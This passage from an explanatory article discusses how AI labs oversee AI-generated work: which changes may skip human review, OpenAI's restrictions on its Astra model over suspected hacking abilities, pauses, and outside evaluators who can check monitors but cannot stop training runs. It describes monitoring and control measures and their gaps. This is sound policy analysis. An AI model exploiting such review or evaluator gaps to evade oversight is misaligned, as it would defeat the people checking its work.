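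A narrower limit makes more sense. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as output. A company could then let through a change to a button's colour but hold back a change to its monitoring software until a person understands it.

Restricting one model doesn't necessarily reduce the total work, either. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. OpenAI says other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. That may well be safer, because the other models weren't suspected of having critical hacking abilities. But if they produce as much work, reviewers will still have nearly as much to check.

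Competition also limits how long one company will wait. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single lab would mostly change who leads, and it wants a way for labs in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others have done so. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop on its own for a while, but they don't show that it would stop for a year while its rivals caught up.

### Bringing in outside evaluators

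Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Evaluators can check whether a company's monitors work, whether it counts incidents honestly and how long its staff take to stop a run, but a few evaluators can't clear a queue that the company's own staff can't keep up with.

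METR's criticism of Anthropic's surveys shows that an outside organisation can find a weak argument in a company's case for its own safety. But there are few such organisations, and most depend on the labs for access, so they have a reason not to offend the labs. Laws that required labs to give access, and stopped them from choosing their own evaluators, would reduce that pressure. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic has called for a government mandate.

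Giving evaluators access also doesn't give them authority over training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the evaluators' tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key figures. The list doesn't include stopping a training run, so an evaluator who thought a pause was ending too early could object but couldn't extend the pause.
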